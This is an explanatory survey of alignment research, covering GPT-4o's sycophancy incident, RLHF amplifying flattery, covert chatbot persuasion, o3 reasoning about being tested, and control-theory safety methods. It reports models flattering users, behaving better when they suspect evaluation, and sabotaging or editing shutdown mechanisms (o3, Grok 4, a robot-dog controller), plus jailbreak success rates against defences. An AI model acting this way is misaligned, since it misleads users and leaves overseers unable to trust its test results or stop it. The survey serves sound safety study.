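Lambert and colleagues warned in 2023 that tuning popular models on users' experiences could create complex feedback loops. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

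OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the new ratings signal, together with changes to memory and training data, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. The other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. Users' approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

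In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In its later account, it added that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. The assumption of a fixed environment was misleading here because an immediate thumbs up could not capture later effects, and because the release tests had not kept up with how people used the product.

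### Flattery from fixed tastes

Training can increase flattery even if people do not change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this from a fixed reward model and the formula for π*, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). For a user with a false belief, training makes agreement more common exactly when exp(r/β) is higher on average among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones.

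Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction, training raises agreement to 41% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 0.25. A more accurate starting model that agrees only 1% of the time would reach just 7%, even with β = 0.25.

The gap in scores comes from the raters. In the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. The reward can therefore favour correction on average even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

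Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Optimising for these scores by picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts but less common on the rest, which were the majority. However, a model trained with PPO agreed with false beliefs more often overall than the model it started from.

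As a remedy, they derive a penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the Sydney example, the penalty would be 0.5. They did not test this exact correction, and it depends on a program that reliably detects such agreement. A model in training might learn to fool that program. They also conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because a rater who shares the misconception will favour agreement.

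### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If chatbots easily changed people's beliefs, the people in their environment would be far from fixed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered US voters, who used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

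| | Eight weeks, covert | One conversation, open |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Median words per conversation in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

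Users of the modified chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the unmodified one to say that their chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is better evidence about people than any simulation, and it counts against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more divisive issues. However, they instructed the model to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. A model trained on approval has no assigned opinion to promote and can agree with whatever the user brings up. When somebody asks whether to leave their husband or stop taking their medication, it doesn't have to wait for a chance to influence them. The GPT-4o update was most worrying in these conversations.

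A smaller result suggests how training on approval might affect persuasion. The researchers gave the chatbot the same opening messages under the covert and the open instructions, then scored the replies with a reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on such a score would therefore discourage open persuasion, even though that was the kind that worked.

### Reasoning about the test

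Even if people stay the same, a model may behave differently in training and in use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 at different stages of training. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story a prompt presents. For example, a model that has to report the same survey answers twice may wonder whether a hidden evaluation compares them.

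They studied a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before o3 received any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero in capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length barely changed.

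Safety training had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported |
| Answering well when high scores block release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
| Recording a reading above a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

The last row looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or merely stopped writing such thoughts down.

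If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test results will understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% of the time otherwise, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will measure a rate of about 6%, while users face 50%.

The evidence that o3 can tell tests from real use is weaker. Over this part of training, it reasoned about grading more often, but it did not get significantly better at identifying which transcripts were real when researchers asked it to. In samples of real traffic, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns, and none of these cases showed the model recognising that it was in real use.

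In the debate around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the main objection to the concept of metagaming was that it is unclear which "scenario" or "narrative" the reasoning is supposed to be outside. The reply conceded that the concept needs better definitions, but pointed out that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had never called metagaming harmful in itself. The objection is serious for coding tasks, where hidden tests are a normal part of the job and a careful programmer would think about them too. But a looser concept has one advantage, because the model often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and a measure that required it to distinguish them would have missed much of this reasoning. The objection does not undermine the claim that o3 reasoned more about how others would score or check its work. The experiments with opposite beliefs about graders showed that late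 checkpoints from an o3 training run also acted on such beliefs.

A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for a direction in the internal activity of six open models that separates test questions from real users' messages. At each model's best layer, a random test question scored as more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no indication that the question might be a test. However, the test questions also differ from real messages in subject and style, so a model could partly separate the two without any concept of being tested.

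In the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released copies from several stages of training, the distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer with supervised fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues' result fits the o3 findings. Pretraining gives the model the distinction, and later training can affect how much the model uses it.

### Why a simulated robot posed no such problem

A robot's policy also runs in two environments, simulation and hardware, and if it has a memory, like OpenAI's cube-solving policy, it can partly tell them apart. But it can detect only physical differences, such as in friction or delay, which its engineers want it to adapt to, and it has no beliefs about which environment the engineers score. When such a policy does worse on hardware, it does so because it lacks skill, and observers can see the failure, such as a dropped cube.

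A language model's training text includes material about examinations and audits. The essay *Demand characteristics* compares the model to a volunteer in a psychology experiment who guesses the purpose of the study and acts accordingly, so that the experiment measures the volunteer's beliefs about it.

Developers also react to what a model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that when developers catch misbehaviour in deployment, they turn it into new tests and work to improve the model's scores on them. This fixes the cases they catch, but it may also favour a model that misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is monitoring it.

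## Which safety methods from control and robotics work on language models?

Control engineers seldom rely on a well-chosen reward alone to keep a machine safe. They also limit its actions, fit a stop button and correct its behavior while it runs. Alignment researchers have tried all of these methods on language models. They have also tried a newer proposal from robotics, which is to make the machine uncertain about what people want.

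### Constraints

A warehouse robot should work quickly and should hardly ever hit anybody. An engineer can combine these aims by subtracting a penalty for each collision, but has to guess how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the robot accepts collisions to save time, and if it is too large, the robot stays in its dock. A constrained Markov decision process gives collisions their own cost function and a limit:

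maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, and b is the limit on that cost. This formulation can express the ceiling on invented references, which a fixed penalty could not.

Training usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training maximises J_R(π) − λ · J_C(π). The algorithm raises λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is below the limit. In 2019 Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei at OpenAI tested this method on simulated robots that had to reach goals without entering hazardous areas. The Lagrangian method kept to its limits more reliably than a more elaborate algorithm designed for constraints.

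*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to language models. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and detailed instructions are helpful but harmful. A rater who has to pick the better answer overall must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Dai and colleagues had raters rank each pair of answers separately on the two, and label each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and labels trained a cost model, whose score should be positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones. The labels are needed to set the zero point, because rankings only show which of two answers is more harmful.

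Suppose somebody asks about mixing household chemicals, and the model can decline, give careful advice or give a recipe for a toxic gas. The reference model gives these answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their helpfulness scores R are 0, 1 and 3. The cost C is 1 for the recipe and 0 for the other answers. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy follows the usual formula with R − λC in place of the reward. The model gives the recipe 75% of the time when λ is 0 and 1% of the time when λ is 5.7. If the recipe's helpfulness score then rises to 5, the rate increases to 7% if λ is fixed at 5.7, but an adjustable λ rises to 7.7 and brings the rate back to 1%.

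Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but reinforcement learning works with averages, so they set a much weaker requirement, that the average cost stay below a threshold. If 90 answers have a cost of −4 and ten harmful ones have a cost of +10, the average is −2.6, which can meet the requirement. The developer can lower the threshold, but limiting the average cost controls the number of harmful answers only indirectly.

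After three rounds of training with this method, human evaluators judged the small open model Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful than before, and its share of harmful answers fell from 53% to about 2.5%.

Researchers have since simplified the procedure. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), Xinmeng Huang and colleagues used the formula for the best policy to calculate λ before training, much as we can for the three chemical answers. Others have combined the constraint with DPO, and *Safe RLHF-V* extends it to models that also accept images as input.

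A developer can also separate helpfulness from harm without a Lagrange multiplier. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score alone on prompts tagged as risky and whenever that score fell below a threshold. The rule applies to each answer separately, so a very safe answer cannot make up for a harmful one. Separate scores may therefore matter more than the Lagrangian method, although only the Lagrangian method can hold the rate of harm at a chosen level.

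### Uncertainty about the objective

A skilled helicopter pilot may be unable to write a reward function for flying. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward from behaviour. It looks for a reward under which the pilot's policy earns at least as much as any other. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every policy then earns the same, so the method needs further assumptions.

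Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which RLHF commonly uses to train reward models. RLHF's reward models are therefore closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, and this part of the method is in everyday use.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone to observe. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player in a game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. The robot holds a probability distribution over θ and updates it based on what the person does.

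In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that staples are better and makes 90, bringing the total value to 46.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, bringing the total to 51. The best demonstration therefore differs from the action that is worth most by itself, and a robot that assumes people simply do what is best for them will misread the demonstration.

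The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action of value u at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(u, 0), which is always at least as much as acting at once (the average of u) or switching itself off (0).

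Suppose u is either +10 or −8. The table shows the value of each choice for robots with different beliefs.

| Robot's probability that u is +10 | Act at once | Wait, if the person is always right | Wait, if the person is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

A robot that is 60% certain gains by leaving the switch alone, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. At 95%, it gains only if the person is wrong less than about 4% of the time. A fully certain robot gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and loses if the person can be wrong.

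The result explains why a fixed reward function might be dangerous, but it depends on the robot having the right kind of uncertainty, so uncertainty is not the general solution it seemed to be. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* showed that a robot can ignore a shutdown command if its designers made an error in its prior beliefs or in the set of rewards it considers possible. A robot that has become confident in a wrong reward will treat the person's objection as a mistake, even though this is when people would most want the switch to work.

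These ideas influenced how researchers think about deference more than how developers train models, partly because they require so much computation. The robot has to reason about every possible θ and about how a person who knows θ would try to teach it. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues managed this for an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant reduced the number of actions people had to take. But a building has a definite set of blocks, and nobody has a comparable list of everything a chatbot's user might want.

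RLHF also removes the uncertainty, because it trains the policy as though the reward model's scores were correct, like the robot in the table's last row. Developers can restore some uncertainty by training several reward models and distrusting answers that the models score differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) found that this greatly reduced over-optimisation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that it did not eliminate over-optimisation, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. For example, if every reward model overrates invented references, their scores will agree and developers won't detect the error this way.

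Language models often ask what a user means, but ordinary training can produce this behavior. CollabLLM made conversations more helpful by using longer training episodes, without a probability distribution over what the user wanted.

### Interruption

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different problem with stop buttons in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to stop the robot and bring it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions to avoid going outside, which its designers never wanted.

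Suppose carrying boxes is worth 10, sorting them 6 and an interrupted trip 0. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of going outside from what happened next, which averages 5, so the robot learns to stay in. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the robot got to take it, so its estimate for going outside stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, as long as the robot goes uninterrupted often enough to learn what would have happened. They also showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible too.

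The policy gradient methods that train language models resemble Sarsa here because they use the score a run actually received. If a run scores zero because an operator stopped it, GRPO makes every step in it less likely, including any that allowed the operator to intervene. Developers can avoid this direct penalty by discarding interrupted runs.

The theorem doesn't cover a system that already knows what a shutdown is. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested such systems in 2025. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems to solve by running commands on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. A model could accept the shutdown or rewrite the shutdown script, a choice much like the one in the gridworld with an off switch. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When it was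 also asked in the prompt to allow itself to be shut down, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The prompt told them to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that accepting shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting.

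Palisade then tested more models and clearer prompts in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Clearer instructions usually helped, but some models, including Grok 4, still interfered with shutdown, and in some conditions the rate reached 97%. Models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most important rules there. Early in 2026, Palisade ran a similar test with a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol. The model could see a person press a shutdown button, and it altered the code behind the button in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and about half of the simulated trials.

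Rajamanoharan and Nanda have the better explanation of the first results, since a wish to survive should not vanish when somebody clarifies an instruction. Palisade suggested that training on mathematics and code may reward models for getting round obstacles. But the off-switch gridworld also predicted this behaviour, with an agent that placed no value on its own survival. Whatever the model's motives, an emergency stop is of limited use if it depends on how carefully somebody worded the original task, so the dispute over motives matters less for the stop button than for predicting other behaviour.

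Engineers wire a robot arm's stop button to the power supply, so it works whatever the arm's control software does. The part of this tradition that transfers best to language models is putting the shutdown mechanism where the model can't interfere with it. OpenAI tried to do this with its central system for halting jobs, whereas Palisade's shutdown script was a file that the model could edit.

### Feedback control while the model writes

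*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. That loop stops when training ends, and several groups have tried to add one that corrects the model while it runs.

Many of them use a control barrier function, a standard tool for avoiding collisions. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't, such as a car's distance from a wall. In discrete time, the controller allows only actions for which

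h(next state) ≥ γ · h(current state)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a car 10 metres from the wall may get no closer than 8 metres at the next step and 6.4 at the one after. It can approach the wall but never hit it. The controller otherwise changes the driver's commands as little as possible.

*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) is the simplest application to text. The state is the text so far, and the control input is the set of probabilities for the next token. The safe set contains texts that a sentiment classifier rates as more positive than negative or neutral. Before each token is chosen, a filter sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the condition, then rescales the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change to the distribution, measured by KL divergence, that meets the condition.

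They tested it with Llama 3 8B on 50 five-token openings from Reddit that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Tokens rejected per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 |
| γ = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 |
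| γ = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | 10,500 |

When γ is 0, the filter only rejects tokens that would stop the classifier from rating the text as positive, which needs no control theory. Values up to 0.8 performed about the same, so restricting tokens gradually as the text neared that threshold added little. At γ = 1, each token has to leave the text at least as positive as before, and one continuation ended in hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter".

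The classifier also has to judge unfinished sentences, despite being trained on complete ones. The filter may block the opening of "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" because the positive part comes later. Looking three tokens ahead helped. With two candidates at each step, this version never produced a non-positive text, whereas choosing the better of two candidates without a constraint did so 30% of the time.

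In *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the state is the language model's internal activity at one layer, and the control input is a correction to that activity. Small neural networks trained on the activity behind safe and unsafe answers define the safe set. When the current activity is outside this set, a formula gives the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token on a small model.

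The researchers measured how often attackers obtained harmful answers. They built the training data using nine standard types of attack, then tested the same types with harmful requests the networks hadn't seen. They used a tenth attack, which adapts to the defence, only for testing.

| Model | Standard attacks, before and after | Adaptive attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 19.6% |
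| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5%, 0% | 70%, 53% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 24.8% |

The defence nearly eliminated the familiar attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma-2-9B. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 13%, while the other models lost little or nothing. Stronger steering made Qwen2-1.5B refuse about three-quarters of a set of harmless prompts.

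A barrier function lets a system operate just inside the safety boundary, where a small error can push it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin ε, using a penalty such as V = log[h/(h − ε)] that grows without limit as the barrier function's value h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The paper builds on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, which models a transformer as a continuously changing system and proves that a controller can keep its output safe by acting on the first token alone.

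Singh and colleagues prove that the system never enters the margin if it starts in a suitable state and stays in a region where the controller can influence the score. They tested this on a toy transformer with two tokens. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier method. But 1.3% of runs entered the margin, probably because a computer applies the control in steps, while the proof assumes it acts continuously. The mathematics also leaves out much of a deployed model, including its separate layers and the random choice of tokens.

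The other main import is the linear quadratic regulator, a method from about 1960 for holding a system near a target without wasting effort. It minimises the sum of squared errors and squared corrections. Suppose the error is 4 and would stay at 4 if left alone. If both terms count equally, the best single correction is 2, which gives a sum of 2² + 2² = 8, whereas correcting everything or nothing gives 16. Over several steps, the method also accounts for how each correction affects later errors.

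Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat the layers of a language model as the time steps of a control problem. The state is the model's activations at each layer, and the control input is a vector added to them. To reduce toxicity, they subtract the average activations on toxic prompts from the average on benign ones, which gives a direction, and steer each layer towards a target value along it. The method needs a linear approximation of each layer. They found that one approximation per layer works reasonably well across different prompts, so they can compute the controller in advance.

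On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 5.14% to 0.12% for Llama-3-8B and from 4.16% to 0.18% for Gemma-2-2B. The best rival methods reached 0.56% and 0.50%. Steering Qwen2.5-32B towards truthfulness raised its truthful answers to misleading questions from 57% to 87%, but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 83% to 75%. Skifstad and colleagues also used the controller to jailbreak models, which is possible because a regulator moves a system towards whatever target somebody sets, safe or not.

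| Work | State | Control input | Safe set or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | Text so far | Next-token probabilities | Texts that a classifier rates positive |
| Tran and colleagues | Activity at one layer | Correction to that activity | Activity that trained networks rate safe |
| Singh and colleagues | Token vectors in an idealised transformer | Push on the first token's vector | Toxicity score below a limit, with a margin |
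| Skifstad and colleagues | Activity at each layer | Vector added at each layer | Target value along a toxicity direction |

The last column shows where the guarantees stop applying. For a car, h is a distance that a sensor can measure, but in these papers it is a classifier's output or a direction estimated from examples. The theorems apply only to that learned quantity. Singh and colleagues bound part of the error. If they replace a toxicity classifier with a smoother version that differs from it by at most 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the smoother version guarantees 0.07 on the original. Nobody has a similar bound on how far the original classifier differs from people's judgement of harm, and an attacker looks for text where the difference is large. Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the learned barrier being right. Miyaoka and Inoue compare the difficulty of designing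 h to that of building a good reward model for RLHF, so the control methods still require someone to specify what people want.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) partly avoids this by defining safety in terms of outcomes. Its guardrail monitors an agent that drives a simulated car or manages an online shopping cart. The state is an encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions, and the control input is its next action. Failure is a collision or a cart over budget, so h is a distance or a sum of money. The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions can still avoid failure. An agent can therefore be outside the safe set well before it fails, for example when a car is going too fast to miss an obstacle.

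The guardrail also replaces a dangerous action with a better one, because refusing to act doesn't help when a car is already moving. A one-billion-parameter model trained on simulated outcomes reached the goal safely in 77% of drives when it drove the car itself, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a controller with full knowledge of the simulator. In the shopping task, the guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training.

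The safe set is still learned, and it was too large, so the guardrail recognised only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover. Pandya and colleagues also point out that their approach needs a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes, which many kinds of agent lack. A guardrail for a shopping agent can track the budget, but the developer of a coding agent has no similar measure of how close the agent is to breaking into somebody else's server.
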